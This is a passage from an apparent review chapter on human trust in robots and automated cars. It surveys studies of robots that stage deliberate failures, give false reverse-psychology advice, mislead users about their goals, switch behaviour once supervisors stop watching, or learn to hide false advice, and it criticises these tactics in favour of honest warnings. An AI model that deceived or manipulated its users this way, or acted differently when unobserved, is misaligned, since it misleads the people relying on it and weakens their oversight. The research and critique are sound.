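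*Trust-Aware Planning* (Zahedi and Sreedharan, 2021) used trust to reduce supervision. A simulated robot took the route its supervisor expected while trust was low, then switched to a more efficient, unexpected route once trust was high and the supervisor was less likely to be watching. The researchers recruited 79 people, who chose in each of ten rounds between monitoring the robot and earning extra points by labelling images. By the last round, trust in this robot averaged 0.74 out of 1, compared with 0.55 for a robot that picked routes at random and 0.39 for one that always took the efficient route. The combined cost of its travel and people's monitoring was also much lower than for a robot that always did what people expected. But the researchers excluded anyone who had monitored three rounds or fewer, which may have removed the most trusting people.

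The plan is safe only if the robot understands the task correctly. Zahedi and Sreedharan warn that a robot unsure of its own model should not lead its user to trust it completely, because nobody would be watching when it went wrong. That warning applies to any robot that is still learning its user's reward weights.

### Failing on purpose

Chen and colleagues then simulated a robot that drops the glass nine times out of ten. Letting it try loses 7.8 points on average, so the person should step in. The researchers also allowed the robot to fail deliberately with any object, and cut the reward for moving a bottle to 0.3 points.

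The robot tested the person's trust by reaching for the can. If the person intervened, the robot reached for the glass next, predicting that they would intervene again. If the person let it take the can, the robot dropped the bottles on purpose to lower their trust before it reached for the glass.

The small reward for bottles makes deliberate drops easier to justify. Three drops give up 0.9 points, so they are worthwhile if they make the person at least 12 percentage points more likely to protect the glass. At the original reward of 1 point per bottle, the increase would have to be 38 percentage points.

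Chen and colleagues also simulated a robot that maximised trust instead of team reward. It reached for the glass at the start, when people were most likely to stop it and so would not see it fail. If they didn't stop it, it lost less trust than it would have later. Over 10,000 runs each, the reward-maximising robot averaged −1.36 points and the trust-maximising one −1.65. This difference was only about 0.06 standard deviations, but it was statistically significant because there were so many runs. The work doesn't show how real people respond to deliberate failures, since these were only simulated.

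### Advice the robot does not believe

Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, studied a planner that can mislead people through its advice. In their simulation, a robot scans 15 sites and recommends whether its human partner should put on heavy protective gear before entering each one. The partner follows the advice with a probability equal to their trust, which the robot predicts with the Beta model. The researchers compared two models of what the partner does when they don't follow the advice. In the disuse model, the partner uses their own judgement, much as in Bhat and colleagues' formula for accepting advice. In the reverse psychology model, they do the opposite of what the robot recommends.

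With the paper's weights on health and time, the penalty for entering a site that contains a threat is 61 points with the gear and 110 without it. For an empty site, the penalty is 50 points with the gear and 6 without it. Suppose the robot calculates a 90% chance of a threat, the partner's trust is 0.3, and the partner uses reverse psychology. The fourth column adds 30 points whenever the advice turns out to be right and so raises trust.

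| Robot's advice | Partner wears the gear | Expected mission reward | Expected reward for gaining trust | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wear the gear (its real view) | 30% | −87.7 | +27 | −60.7 |
| Go without the gear | 70% | −71.8 | +3 | −68.8 |

If the robot is rewarded only for the mission, it earns more by recommending the opposite of what it has calculated to be best. The false advice will probably look like a failure, which lowers trust further and makes the partner even more likely to do the opposite next time. The planner can therefore end up favoring advice that lowers trust. With the added reward, honest advice earns more than false advice.

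Guo and colleagues' reward for trust started at about 30 points and fell almost to zero by the fifteenth site, where the robot went back to manipulating distrustful partners. When trust started at 0.33 and the robot's sensors were accurate, the reward raised final trust from 0.22 to 0.35 but lowered the average mission score from −768 to −833. When trust started at 0.67, the reward barely lowered the score.

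The robot manipulates the user only under the reverse psychology model, which assumes that people who distrust the robot do the opposite of what it recommends. Under the disuse model, they use their own judgement instead, so false advice only makes the right choice less likely and the robot never gives it. Guo and colleagues support the reverse psychology model with research on how people treat each other, not on how they treat robots. When the robot assumed this model but distrustful partners were really using their own judgement, it scored −809 instead of −711. A designer would need good evidence that a particular user does the opposite of what the robot recommends to justify the manipulation even on performance alone.

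### Rewarding the robot for trust

The size of the trust reward was a guess, so Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*, worked out how to limit what it costs. They give the robot an extra reward at each step of

γ·Φ(trust afterwards) − Φ(trust before)

where Φ assigns a value to each state of trust and γ, slightly below 1, discounts later rewards. When these rewards are discounted and added up over N steps, the terms in the middle cancel, leaving γ^N·Φ(final trust) − Φ(starting trust). The robot can't collect extra reward by repeatedly losing trust and winning it back. The designer chooses the largest acceptable loss in task reward, ε, and the loss stays within it if the values of Φ at the possible end states differ by no more than ε/γ^N.

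In simulations of the search task with reverse-psychology partners, a larger ε made the robot give honest advice at more levels of trust. With ε at 300, the robot gave honest advice in most cases, but 300 points is nearly the total penalty for entering three dangerous sites without gear.

The method can also steer trust towards a target t* by rewarding the robot when trust moves closer to it and penalising it when trust moves away. This version resembles calibration, but Guo and colleagues tested only the one that raises trust. Someone has to choose t*, and the right value changes as the robot learns. A single target can't represent a robot that is reliable with bottles but unreliable with glasses. The target also doesn't limit how the robot reaches it, so when trust is too high, the robot could earn the reward by dropping bottles on purpose just as well as by giving an accurate warning.

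Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi (2023) found a worse problem in *ToP-ToM*, where a robot learned reverse psychology without anyone programming it to. They simulated the card game Cheat, in which a player puts cards face down and may lie about what they are. The robot knew whether the opponent was lying and advised its human teammate whether to challenge. Trained on 8,000 games and rewarded only for team performance, it learned to give a distrustful teammate the wrong advice so that they would do the opposite. When trust was low, the teammate made the right call 73% of the time, compared with 53% when the advice was random.

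Yu and colleagues then added a reward for trust that applied only when trust was low. Successful uses of reverse psychology fell from 3,938 to 1,660. Before the change, 88% of them led the teammate to challenge a lying opponent, which turned the cards over and exposed the false advice. Afterwards, 88% led the teammate not to challenge an honest opponent, so the cards stayed face down. Trust in the simulation changes only after a challenge, so the new reward partly encouraged keeping false advice hidden. The share of right calls at low trust also fell to 42%, worse than with random advice.

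A similar danger exists with real people. In the delivery study by Mangalindan and colleagues, denial was best at preserving high trust, so a robot rewarded for keeping trust high could learn to deny its mistakes.

### Drawing the user in

A robot can also mislead people about what it is trying to do. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) gives an example in which a person and a robot set a table. Both want more plates on it but would rather the other carried them. If the person knows how little the robot minds carrying plates, the robot brings four, earning 2.4 points for itself and 4 for the person. If the person is unsure, the robot can bring one plate and stop. A trusting person concludes that carrying is hard for it and brings two more. The robot now earns 2.8 points and the person only 2, and the table has three plates instead of four.

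Misleading behaviour did not always hurt the person. In another of their simulations, a robot first pushed a table away from its goal to convince the person to take over, and both ended up with lower costs.

Losey and Sadigh then had ten people use a keyboard to balance a simulated pendulum with a robot's help. The robot always helped in half of the trials, and in the other half it began by unbalancing the pendulum so that the person would do more. People put in significantly more effort when it did this, but the pendulum stayed upright for less time. They also agreed less that the robot's goal was to keep the pendulum upright (3.45 out of 7, compared with 5.60), although that was one of its goals. Yet they felt they understood the two robots about equally well.

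The researchers suggest this could help in rehabilitation, where patients may let a robot do too much of the work. They didn't compare it with a robot that asked the person to take over. The false impression also affects what a robot learns from its user. Someone who thinks the robot is trying to topple the pendulum will push against it, and those pushes give the robot little evidence of how that person would want a cooperative robot to behave.

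### A car that keeps drivers guessing

Influence of this kind tends to wear off. *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2022) found that when people drove repeatedly alongside an automated car, the car influenced them for longer if its behaviour was less predictable. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) reports that existing methods work for a few encounters and then fail as people adapt.

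In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (July 2026), Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues tried to keep the influence while losing less trust. Their automated car has to merge into a lane in front of a human driver. The car estimates how strongly the driver expects it to give way, and chooses its movements using a weighted sum of two terms. The influence term favours movements that leave the driver unsure, and the trust term favours movements that make the car's intentions clear. A separate limit rules out movements that look too risky. "Trust" in this formula therefore means predictability, and only the questionnaire measured people's attitude.

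Thirty people drove in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals and encountered each of three controllers 20 times. One controller used only the trust cost and another used only the influence cost. The third normally used the trust cost but switched to the influence cost when fewer than 60% of its last five merges had succeeded, or when the driver seemed to expect it to yield.

| Median rating (1 to 7) | Trust only | Influence only | Switching |
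|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the car to behave safely | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Felt comfortable | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Felt tense or uneasy | 3 | 5 | 5 |

Drivers learned to take advantage of the predictable car and gave way to it less over time. The switching car got them to yield about as well as the influence-only car did, and they trusted it significantly more than the influence-only car (p = 0.013). But their median trust rating for the switching car was 3, below the middle of the scale, and they were significantly less comfortable with it than with the predictable car. Mun and colleagues also ran the switching controller on a real vehicle, which merged successfully in repeated encounters with a human driver. They report no trust ratings from that test.

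The researchers conclude from a simulation that the car influences drivers by being unpredictable. A car that was assertive but predictable let simulated drivers advance as far as the accommodating car did. However, the researchers had programmed those drivers to become aggressive once they were sure what the car would do. Real drivers might well give way to a car that asserts itself in the same lawful way every time, but the study didn't test this on them.

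### Guarding against overtrust or deceiving the user

The best defence of staged behaviour comes from the example of the fragile glass. A user who overtrusts the robot is about to let it break the glass, and the robot could prevent that by deliberately dropping a few bottles, which would do little harm. Chen and colleagues' arm couldn't speak, so it had no other obvious way to warn the user. The user and the robot also shared the same score, so the user gained from the deception, unlike the person who ended up carrying extra plates.

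However, the drops also lead the user to believe that the robot is bad at moving bottles, when it is good at it. The user's trust becomes more accurate for the glass but less accurate for the bottles. This counts as calibration in Chen and colleagues' model because the model represents trust as a single number, but the user's trust does not meet Lee and See's standard of specificity.

Staged failures also make real ones less informative. Suppose a capable robot fails 5% of the time and a clumsy one 50%, so a failure is 10-to-1 evidence that the robot is clumsy. If capable robots also stage failures in 30% of the attempts that would have succeeded, they fail about 34% of the time, and a failure is only 1.5-to-1 evidence of clumsiness. Users who know this have good reason to discount a real warning sign. Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that people do not expect the robot to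 deceive them, but this may stop being true once robots deceive people regularly.

Deliberate failures also make it harder for the robot to learn what the user wants. If it drops a bottle on purpose and the user then takes over, the user is partly reacting to the drop, so the robot learns less about how they want the table cleared. The robot could correct for this, but only as well as it can predict how its deception affects the user. These drawbacks seem to outweigh a gain of 0.29 points in a simulation, especially when a plain warning would protect the glass as well.

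### What an honest robot can still do

A useful test of a method is whether it would still work if the robot told the user what it was doing. Moving the bottles first passes this test easily, because the robot can say that it will start with the unbreakable objects so that the user can see how it handles them. If its success with bottles is weak evidence that it can handle glasses, it should add that bottles are easier.

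A robot can also plan around the user's trust by choosing when to ask for help. In *When To Seek Help*, Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024) had people supervise a simulated robot that took objects off grocery shelves. The team earned 3 points if the robot succeeded alone, lost 4 if it failed, earned 1 if it asked the person to do the job, and earned nothing if the person interrupted. The robot succeeded 75% of the time on objects behind obstacles, so an uninterrupted attempt was worth 1.25 points on average. The fitted model predicted that people with high trust would allow 94% of these attempts and people with low trust 43%, which reduced the average value of an attempt to 1.18 points with high trust and 0.54 with low trust. Since asking earned 1 point, the planner asked for help with these objects unless the probability of high trust was above 0.73.

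That threshold is almost exactly where the two options are equally good for the next object alone. The robot gains by responding to current trust, but it would behave in nearly the same way if it ignored how asking affects later trust. In a test with 18 people, the robot scored a median of 84 points, compared with 69 for one that never asked, and people trusted it more (50.7 versus 44.9 out of 100). The study didn't include a robot that always asked about difficult objects, so it's unclear how much of the benefit came from tracking trust. An honest robot should also tell trusting supervisors about the 25% risk of failure, since they are the ones who let it try.

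Open warnings can replace staged failures. *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect* (2021) proposes spoken, visual or audible cues that lower trust when it is too high and repair it when it is too low. People may ignore a warning more easily than a crash, but the robot could show them a recording of a glass it really dropped. A rehabilitation robot can also tell a patient that it will help less today so that the patient does more of the exercise.

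The effect of a robot's honest signals still depends on how much people trust it. *Trust-Aware Embodied Bayesian Persuasion for Mixed-Autonomy* (2025) models a human driver who meets an automated car at an intersection and only partly believes its signals. The driver's new belief is (1 − θ) times their old belief plus θ times what a fully trusting driver would conclude, where θ is their trust. For example, if a driver with a θ of 0.5 thought there was a 30% chance that the car would go first, and full trust would raise this to 90%, they end up at 60%. Drivers would probably trust a car less if it had misled drivers before, so its truthful signals would change their beliefs less.

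Reverse psychology fails the test, because a user who knows about it can work out the robot's real recommendation. Unpredictable merging is less clear, because a manufacturer could announce that its cars only sometimes yield, and other drivers still couldn't tell what to expect. The objection is therefore less that it deceives those drivers than that it makes them uneasy in order to get past them, without their consent.

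Building trust so that the user will stop watching is harder to justify when the robot is still learning. An honest robot would have to tell the user that it will act differently from what they expect once they look away. Many users would then keep watching, and they would be right to while the robot is still uncertain about their reward weights.

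## How drivers come to trust automated cars

Many drivers already have to supervise a car that mostly drives itself. Adaptive cruise control adjusts only the car's speed and its distance from the car ahead. Partial automation also steers, but the driver must watch the road throughout. Conditional automation lets the driver look away until the car signals them to take over, which is called a takeover request. Looking down at a phone is therefore overreliance in a partially automated car, but it can be appropriate in a conditionally automated one.

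The cars in these studies did not learn from their drivers, but the drivers' trust still changed a lot because they gained experience with the cars and forgot some of what they had read about them.

### What drivers hear before the first drive

A description of a car can affect trust in it for weeks. Beggiato and Krems showed this in a 2013 experiment, which Beggiato's doctoral thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, describes in full. In a simulator, 51 people drove the same 56 km of motorway three times within six weeks. They all used the same adaptive cruise control but had read different descriptions of it. One group of 17 read a correct description of its limits. Another read an idealised description that left out the problems they would meet, and the last group read about extra problems that never occurred.

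Trust grew steadily among the people given the correct description. It also grew, from a lower starting point, among those who had read about imaginary problems. Among those given the idealised description, trust was higher only at the beginning, then fell over the three drives and did not recover.

The drivers also did a visual task on a screen, and the researchers used their pace on it as a sign of how alert they were to the road. People who knew the system's real limits slowed down on the task before situations it might not handle. People given the idealised description began to do this only after encountering the problem once. Those who had read about imaginary problems were already less alert to them by the second drive.

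They were right to relax, since those problems never occurred. But a driver who has never met a problem can't tell whether it is impossible or only rare, and drivers seem to forget real limits in the same way. The thesis also reports a study on real roads, in which 15 people read the owner's manual and then drove a car with adaptive cruise control ten times along the same route within two months. They tended to forget limits that they had read about but not encountered.

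A description that raises trust can also make people slower to take over driving. In a 2018 experiment by Körber and colleagues, 40 people received an introduction that either promoted or lowered trust before a 17-minute simulated drive with conditional automation. Those whose introduction promoted trust reported more trust and looked less at the road and more at a side task. When they had to take over to avoid an obstacle, they took 1.15 seconds longer on average, and six of them hit it, compared with none in the other group. If the groups were the same size, all six collisions would fall in one group by chance only about 2% of the time.

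One of the experiment's results is hard to reconcile with the rest. In two situations where taking over was optional, the odds of overruling the car were 3.65 and 5 times higher in the group with the trust-promoting introduction. The introductions may have changed other things besides trust, such as what people expected the car to do next.

Honest warnings about malfunctions don't necessarily reduce people's trust in an automated car. In *The more you know*, Kraus et al. (2019) told some participants in detail why the car might malfunction and let them experience a malfunction during practice. Before the main drive, these participants' trust averaged 5.19 out of 7, not significantly different from the 5.33 among those who had received little information. Manufacturers therefore have less reason to fear frank descriptions than they might think, although the study used a simulator and nobody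 was deciding whether to buy the car.

### The first drives

Trust usually rises while nothing goes wrong. In the first of two simulator experiments by Kraus et al., the car overtook other vehicles by itself seven times on a motorway. Among the 15 people who experienced no malfunction during the main drive, trust rose from 4.88 to 5.72. In the second experiment, it rose from 5.66 to 6.22 in a comparable group of 13. Most participants were young adults recruited at a university.

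*Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, by Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues, also describes the 15 drivers on real roads, who showed a similar pattern over a longer period. Their trust changed most during the first drive and less with each later one. It settled at a fairly high level after the fifth drive, by which time they had driven about 185 km in three and a half hours.

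That leaves drivers little time to encounter rare problems. Suppose a car needs its driver's help at random, once every 1,000 km on average. Only about 17% of drivers would encounter the problem in their first 185 km. The others would settle on a level of trust without having seen it, and by then they might be forgetting what they had read in the manual.

Drivers' growing trust also shows in where they look. In a simulator study by Hergeth and colleagues (2016), 35 people did a visually demanding task while a highly automated car drove. Those who reported more trust tended to check on the automation less often, and people whose trust rose during the session checked less as it went on. *Investigating shifts in driver attention and trust* (2025) likewise reports that people with higher trust looked more often and for longer at displays inside the vehicle, particularly when the car was driving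 itself or handing over control. They also turned to a tablet sooner.

These are correlations, so they don't show that trust made people look away. Körber and colleagues come closer to showing this, because they changed the introduction people received and saw their gaze change too. But gaze measures how much drivers rely on the car. Whether they trust it too much depends on what the car requires of them, and a driver of a conditionally automated car who never glances up may still take over in time.

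### After a malfunction or a takeover request

In the experiments by Kraus et al., some people's cars malfunctioned halfway through the drive. The car gave a warning, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road by itself. The researchers measured trust before the malfunction, just after it, and again after the car had done another overtaking manoeuvre without trouble.

| Group | Before | Just after | Later |
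|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, malfunction | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 |
| Experiment 1, no malfunction | 5.33 | 5.22 | 5.49 |
| Experiment 2, malfunction, little information | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
| Experiment 2, no malfunction, little information | 5.98 | 6.09 | 6.11 |
| Experiment 2, malfunction, detailed information and practice | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |
| Experiment 2, no malfunction, detailed information and practice | 5.73 | 5.61 | 5.93 |

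Among people who weren't given detailed information, trust dipped after the malfunction and soon recovered. Part of the dip may come from the questionnaire, which had seven questions just after the malfunction but only five before and later. Compared with the average of the earlier and later ratings, trust fell by 0.66 and 0.45 points in the two groups that had a malfunction without detailed information. In the matching groups whose cars worked, it fell by 0.19 points in one experiment and rose by 0.05 in the other. The malfunction itself therefore lowered trust by about half a point.

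Trust recovered faster than predicted by the Beta model that Guo and Yang fitted to people working with drones. For the model to match the averages from the first experiment, one trouble-free overtaking manoeuvre would have to count about four times as much as the malfunction, although failures normally count more than successes. People may have seen the malfunction as a temporary problem that the car had handled safely.

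Trust that recovers after a malfunction does not necessarily match the car's reliability. By the end of the drive, people whose car had malfunctioned trusted it about as much as people whose car had not (5.99 and 5.72 in the first experiment, 5.96 and 6.22 for those with little information in the second). But a car that stops itself once in 23 miles is much less reliable than one that never does. Drivers who learned from the malfunction should have trusted the car less, unless they had good reason to think it would not happen again.

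The evidence that detailed information protects trust is weaker than it looks. Trust dipped significantly among the 11 people who had not received this information but not among the 12 who had, and Kraus et al. did not directly test whether the two groups' dips differed. The informed group had also practised with a malfunction, so the experiment can't separate the effect of explaining a failure from the effect of having seen one.

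These results seem to contradict the thesis, in which unexpected problems permanently lowered trust. The type of problem probably explains the difference. Drivers don't have to do anything when a single malfunction ends in a safe stop, but the limits of the adaptive cruise control came up again on later drives, and the driver had to step in each time. People can dismiss one failure as bad luck more easily than a recurring weakness.

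A takeover request can lower trust too, even though the car is working as designed. In the first experiment, average trust fell from 5.52 to 5.28 after the first request and then returned to 5.52. Trust did not recover after a second request at the end of the drive. It fell from 5.72 to 5.12 and then to 5.02 in the group without a malfunction, and from 5.99 to 5.80 and then to 5.50 in the group with one. The only evidence that this loss lasted is one final rating, which people gave on the longer questionnaire soon after the automation resumed driving.

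If drivers trust a car less because it asks for help, a manufacturer that wants high trust ratings has a reason to make it ask less often. But a timely request is some of the best evidence a driver can get about what the car cannot handle.

How well drivers understand those limits may matter more in an emergency than how much they trust the car. In *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015) studied 26 people, some of whom already used the system. They found that drivers' understanding of the system influenced how they reacted when it failed, but they found no such effect for trust. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect, and Körber and colleagues did find slower reactions in their more trusting group. Still, a driver may trust the car a great deal in general and be ready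 for the one situation it can't handle, which is what Lee and See meant by specificity.

### After weeks and months

Evidence about longer use comes mainly from partial automation on real roads and mostly concerns behaviour. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (IIHS, 2024) describes two studies by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, and the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

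In one study, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. The car's Autopilot system measured attention only by the turning force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel. If it detected none for a short time, it showed a reminder, which the driver could clear by nudging the wheel. If the driver did not respond, the alarms grew stronger, and eventually the car slowed to a stop and locked the driver out of the system for the rest of the trip.

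Over about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers triggered 3,858 warnings, or roughly one every three miles. About half came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel. Only 72 escalated, and 16 of those ended in a lockout, 12 of them for the same driver.

Between the first week and the fourth, the number of initial reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, while the number of escalations fell by 64% because drivers had learned to respond in time. They also spent more of the time around each reminder looking away, doing other things or driving with both hands off the wheel. Anyone who judged attention by the number of escalations would have concluded that these drivers were becoming more careful. IIHS notes that the effect on safety is hard to judge, because long lapses are more dangerous than short ones, but frequent short lapses can also add up.

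In the other study, researchers lent 29 people a 2017 Volvo S90 for a month. The car had a system called Pilot Assist, which required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. They ate, groomed themselves and used electronic devices more often with the system on than when driving unassisted on highways. The researchers divided them into three groups by the version of the software in their car. Two groups became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third was distracted more than 30% of the time from the start and stayed that way.

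The increase over the month looks like growing trust, and IIHS suggests that the drivers became bolder or more complacent as they got used to the system. Boredom or practice at avoiding the warnings could also produce this pattern. Researchers would need repeated trust ratings to tell these explanations apart.

Other studies support the general finding but not every detail. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies, 19 on the road and 22 in simulators, with 1,482 people in total. With partial automation, drivers were more likely to look away from the road and do other things, but their mental workload was no different overall. Most of the studies lasted no more than three hours. Those by Dunn, Noble, Reagan, Cooper and their respective colleagues followed drivers on the road for at least four weeks,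 with mixed results.

| Study | Drivers | Duration | With partial automation, compared with manual driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dunn and colleagues, first sample | 30 | At least a year | Eyes off the road more; more tasks that used the eyes or hands |
| Dunn and colleagues, second sample | 120 | At least a year | No difference in either |
| Noble and colleagues | 19 | Up to a year | Eyes off the road more; no more visual tasks overall, but more phone browsing |
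| Reagan and colleagues | 10 | Four weeks | No overall difference, but more phone handling in the second part |
| Cooper and colleagues | 30 | Six to eight weeks | No difference in tasks that used the hands |

Some of this variation may come from when people choose to use the system. Drivers are likely to switch it on when the road is easy, and they might look away more on easy roads even without it. Comparing driving with and without the system would then exaggerate its effect. Cooper and colleagues compared drives in which people used partial automation throughout with drives in which they used none, and found no difference. But experiments in which researchers decided whether drivers used the system have also found more distraction with it, so drivers' choices can't explain all of the increase.

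Experience also seems to matter. In two studies that Vasta and Biondi include, of 32 and 23 people, drivers who were already used to partial automation spent more time on other activities while it was on. This fits the increase over a month in two of the Volvo groups, although people who enjoy doing other things at the wheel may also be more likely to buy such cars.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration and the Dutch Safety Board have analysed fatal crashes linked to driver assistance. Vasta and Biondi cite preliminary US crash data as a sign that drivers may disengage more when they use partial automation. Crash reports can show how overreliance does harm but not how common it is, because they leave out drivers who looked away and didn't crash.

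### What a software update changes

An update can change a car's limits overnight without changing what the driver remembers about them. The Volvos in the three-year IIHS study received two updates, one that improved how the car stayed in its lane and one that improved the attention reminders. Of the three groups, one drove before both updates, one between them and one after both.

Only the last group did not become more distracted over the month. However, the researchers were by then recruiting only people who drove a lot on highways, and they could not say whether the software had made any difference. Each group also drove with only one version of the software, so nobody had to revise what they knew about an earlier one. No published study appears to have asked the same drivers, before and after an update, what their car could not do.

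The earlier findings suggest that such a study might find that an update makes the car safer per kilometre but leaves far fewer drivers who know from experience that a problem exists. Suppose the problem occurs every 1,000 km after the update instead of every 200 km. The share of new drivers who meet it in their first 185 km would fall from about 60% to 17%. People who already owned the car might stay on guard for a while out of habit, but then they too would start to forget a limit they no longer met.

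An update that changes which situations a car handles badly could be worse. If the car now copes better with sharp bends but less well with low sun, a driver used to the old version will watch closely in the bends, where there is no longer any need, and relax at sunset. Their average level of trust might be about right, but they would trust the car too little in bends and too much in low sun.

The thesis recommends periodic reminders, for example on the car's display, of limits that drivers haven't encountered. After an update, a reminder could list both the limits that remain and those the update removed. Researchers could test this by asking owners, before an update and a few weeks after it, which road situations on a list need their attention. A car that learned from its driver would raise the same problem after every lesson. Listing the changes would also be harder, since the car's designers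 might not know exactly what it had learned.

### Estimating a driver's trust during the drive

If a car could tell that its driver trusted it too much, it could ask them to take over earlier. Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, developed a model for this purpose that tracks the driver's trust, perceived risk and mental workload, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The model updates all three every second. For trust, the formula is

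trust next second = a·(trust now) + b·d + c

Here d is 1 on a difficult stretch of road and 0 otherwise, and b is the effect of the difficulty. The parameter a sets how slowly trust changes, and c helps set the level where it settles. Risk and workload have formulas of the same form with their own parameters. The model predicts that the driver will use the automation if their trust is above a personal threshold, their perceived risk is below one, or their workload is above one. That makes 12 parameters to fit for each driver.

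For example, suppose a driver has a = 0.98, b = −0.01, c = 0.016 and a trust threshold of 0.6. On an easy road, trust settles at 0.8. When the car enters a construction zone, trust starts to fall towards 0.3 and drops below the threshold after 26 seconds. If the driver's perceived risk and workload give them no other reason to use the automation, the model predicts that they will switch it off at that point.

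Sixteen people drove through a simulated town with several construction zones. They could turn the automation on or off, and they rated their trust, workload and the risk of an accident whenever the car stopped at certain junctions. For 13 of the 16 people, the model fitted to the whole drive was right at least 80% of the time about whether the automation was on. For nine people, its typical error on all three ratings was at most 0.1.

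The 80% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a driver who seldom touches the switch is easy to predict without knowing anything about their trust. For three of the 13 drivers, none of the model's thresholds took effect, so it predicted that they would never change what they were doing. For one of them, that prediction was still right 90% of the time.

A better test is to fit the model to the first half of a drive and use it to predict the second. Jeevanandam and Jain did this for the seven drivers the model had fitted best. Its predictions were right more than 80% of the time for four drivers, and 67%, 41% and 36% of the time for the other three. The average across all seven was 71%. For one driver, the model used seven sets of ratings and about five minutes of driving to predict all three times the driver took over in the second half.

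The model also doesn't describe how drivers learn. Its only input is the difficulty of the road, and the car never made a mistake, so the model can't predict how trust changes after a failure. In this formula, a positive c can also keep a stable level of trust above zero, so the positive values don't necessarily mean that trust, risk and workload all rose steadily over time, which is how Jeevanandam and Jain interpret them.

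In August 2026, the same researchers, Jeevanandam and Jain, published *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation*. Their new method accounts for more uncertainty by keeping a range of values that a driver's trust could have instead of a single estimate. Every second, it widens the range to allow for changes it can't predict, then removes the values that don't fit what the driver is doing. Suppose trust could be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.72 and the driver turns the automation off. If this driver has only done so when trust was below 0.65, the range shrinks to between 0.45 and 0.65. A rating of 0.6, give or take 0.05, then narrows it to between 0.55 and 0.65. If no value fits all the evidence, the method refits its model when the next rating arrives.

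The method also identifies which states matter for each person. One driver tended to use the automation when perceived risk was below 0.3 and trust was above 0.65, so the car could stop asking that driver about workload.

Twenty people drove through the same simulated town. The researchers left out three who never switched the automation on or off during the first part of the drive, and two who crashed. They say they analysed the other 15, but their results list 14. For 11 of these, the estimated range overlapped with at least 75% of the driver's later ratings. Each person seems to have given only a handful of those ratings, so 75% may mean three out of four. A wide range is also more likely to overlap with a rating. The estimates for one driver matched every rating while covering 38% of possible values, and those for another did so while covering only 0.4%.

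The researchers then used a model to predict whether each driver would be using the automation up to a minute later. They scored it by how often it gave a higher probability of use to a moment when the automation was on than to one when it was off, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Seconds ahead | Model without new observations | Particle filter | Set-based method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
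| 30 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| 45 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| 60 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

A particle filter, like Li and colleagues' method, weighs many guesses against the evidence. The set-based method had the best average every time, but scores varied a lot between drivers, with standard deviations of 0.20 to 0.24, and the researchers report no test of whether the differences could be due to chance. They also put the particle filter at a disadvantage by using the largest error that the set-based method allows as the filter's typical error, so the filter was set up to assume that drivers' trust changes more erratically. Oddly, predictions a minute ahead scored better than predictions 15 seconds ahead. The longer predictions may have skipped some difficult moments near the start of the test.

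The drivers the method could not handle may matter most. A driver with severe overtrust would leave the automation on whatever happens, giving the car no change in behaviour to learn from. The car would need other evidence about such drivers. Azevedo-Sa and colleagues, cited by Jeevanandam and Jain, estimated trust from eye movements, use of the system and performance on a side task. Bodily signals are another possibility, though the TRUCE-AV results have not yet shown that they work for drivers new to the system.

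Jeevanandam and Jain describe the simulated cars as conditionally automated, but in the 2025 experiment they told people to pay attention and be ready to take over at all times, as drivers must with partial automation. A threshold fitted under those instructions might be wrong for a driver who is allowed to look away. Before a car acts on such estimates, someone should test whether earlier takeover requests for trusting drivers prevent collisions. These drivers might need about 1.15 seconds more warning, based on the extra time Körber and colleagues measured.

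### Cars with no driver

Most of these measures become meaningless for a passenger in a driverless taxi, who can't take over. The service is meant to let passengers look at their phones for the whole trip. They rely on the car by getting in, and after that they can do little to protect themselves if their trust was misplaced. How well their trust is calibrated therefore depends mostly on what they know before the ride, when they have the least experience.

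Surveys about driverless taxis need to separate people who have ridden in one from people who haven't, but higher trust among riders doesn't show that riding builds trust, because people who already trust the taxis may be more likely to ride. Suppose that 30% of a city's residents trust the taxis, and that 20% of those residents ride in one, compared with 5% of everyone else. Even if riding never changes anyone's mind, 63% of riders will trust the taxis, compared with 27% of people who have never ridden.

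Riding in automated taxis probably raises trust to some extent, since trust rose during uneventful drives in both the simulator and the road studies. But the drivers in those studies could take the wheel at any moment, and a passenger might find the same experience less reassuring. To measure the effect, researchers could offer free rides to a random half of a group of volunteers and later ask all the volunteers how much they trust the taxis.

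If passengers trust an automated taxi more after one smooth trip, that is little evidence that their trust matches how safe the taxi is. A serious failure may be so rare that a passenger could ride every day for years without seeing one, so passengers can't judge from their own experience whether the taxi is safer than a human driver. For that they need crash records covering far more trips than any one person will take.

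## Learning how passengers want to be driven

Two cars can take the same road lawfully and still drive quite differently. One keeps a long gap and brakes early, while the other closes up and brakes late. Researchers call this driving style, and it is a case of value alignment much like the dish arm's. The features include speed, following distance and how hard the car brakes, and each passenger weights them differently. Mo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving*, score a ride with the formula

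cost = w1·(slowness) + w2·(harsh acceleration and braking) + w3·(motion sickness)

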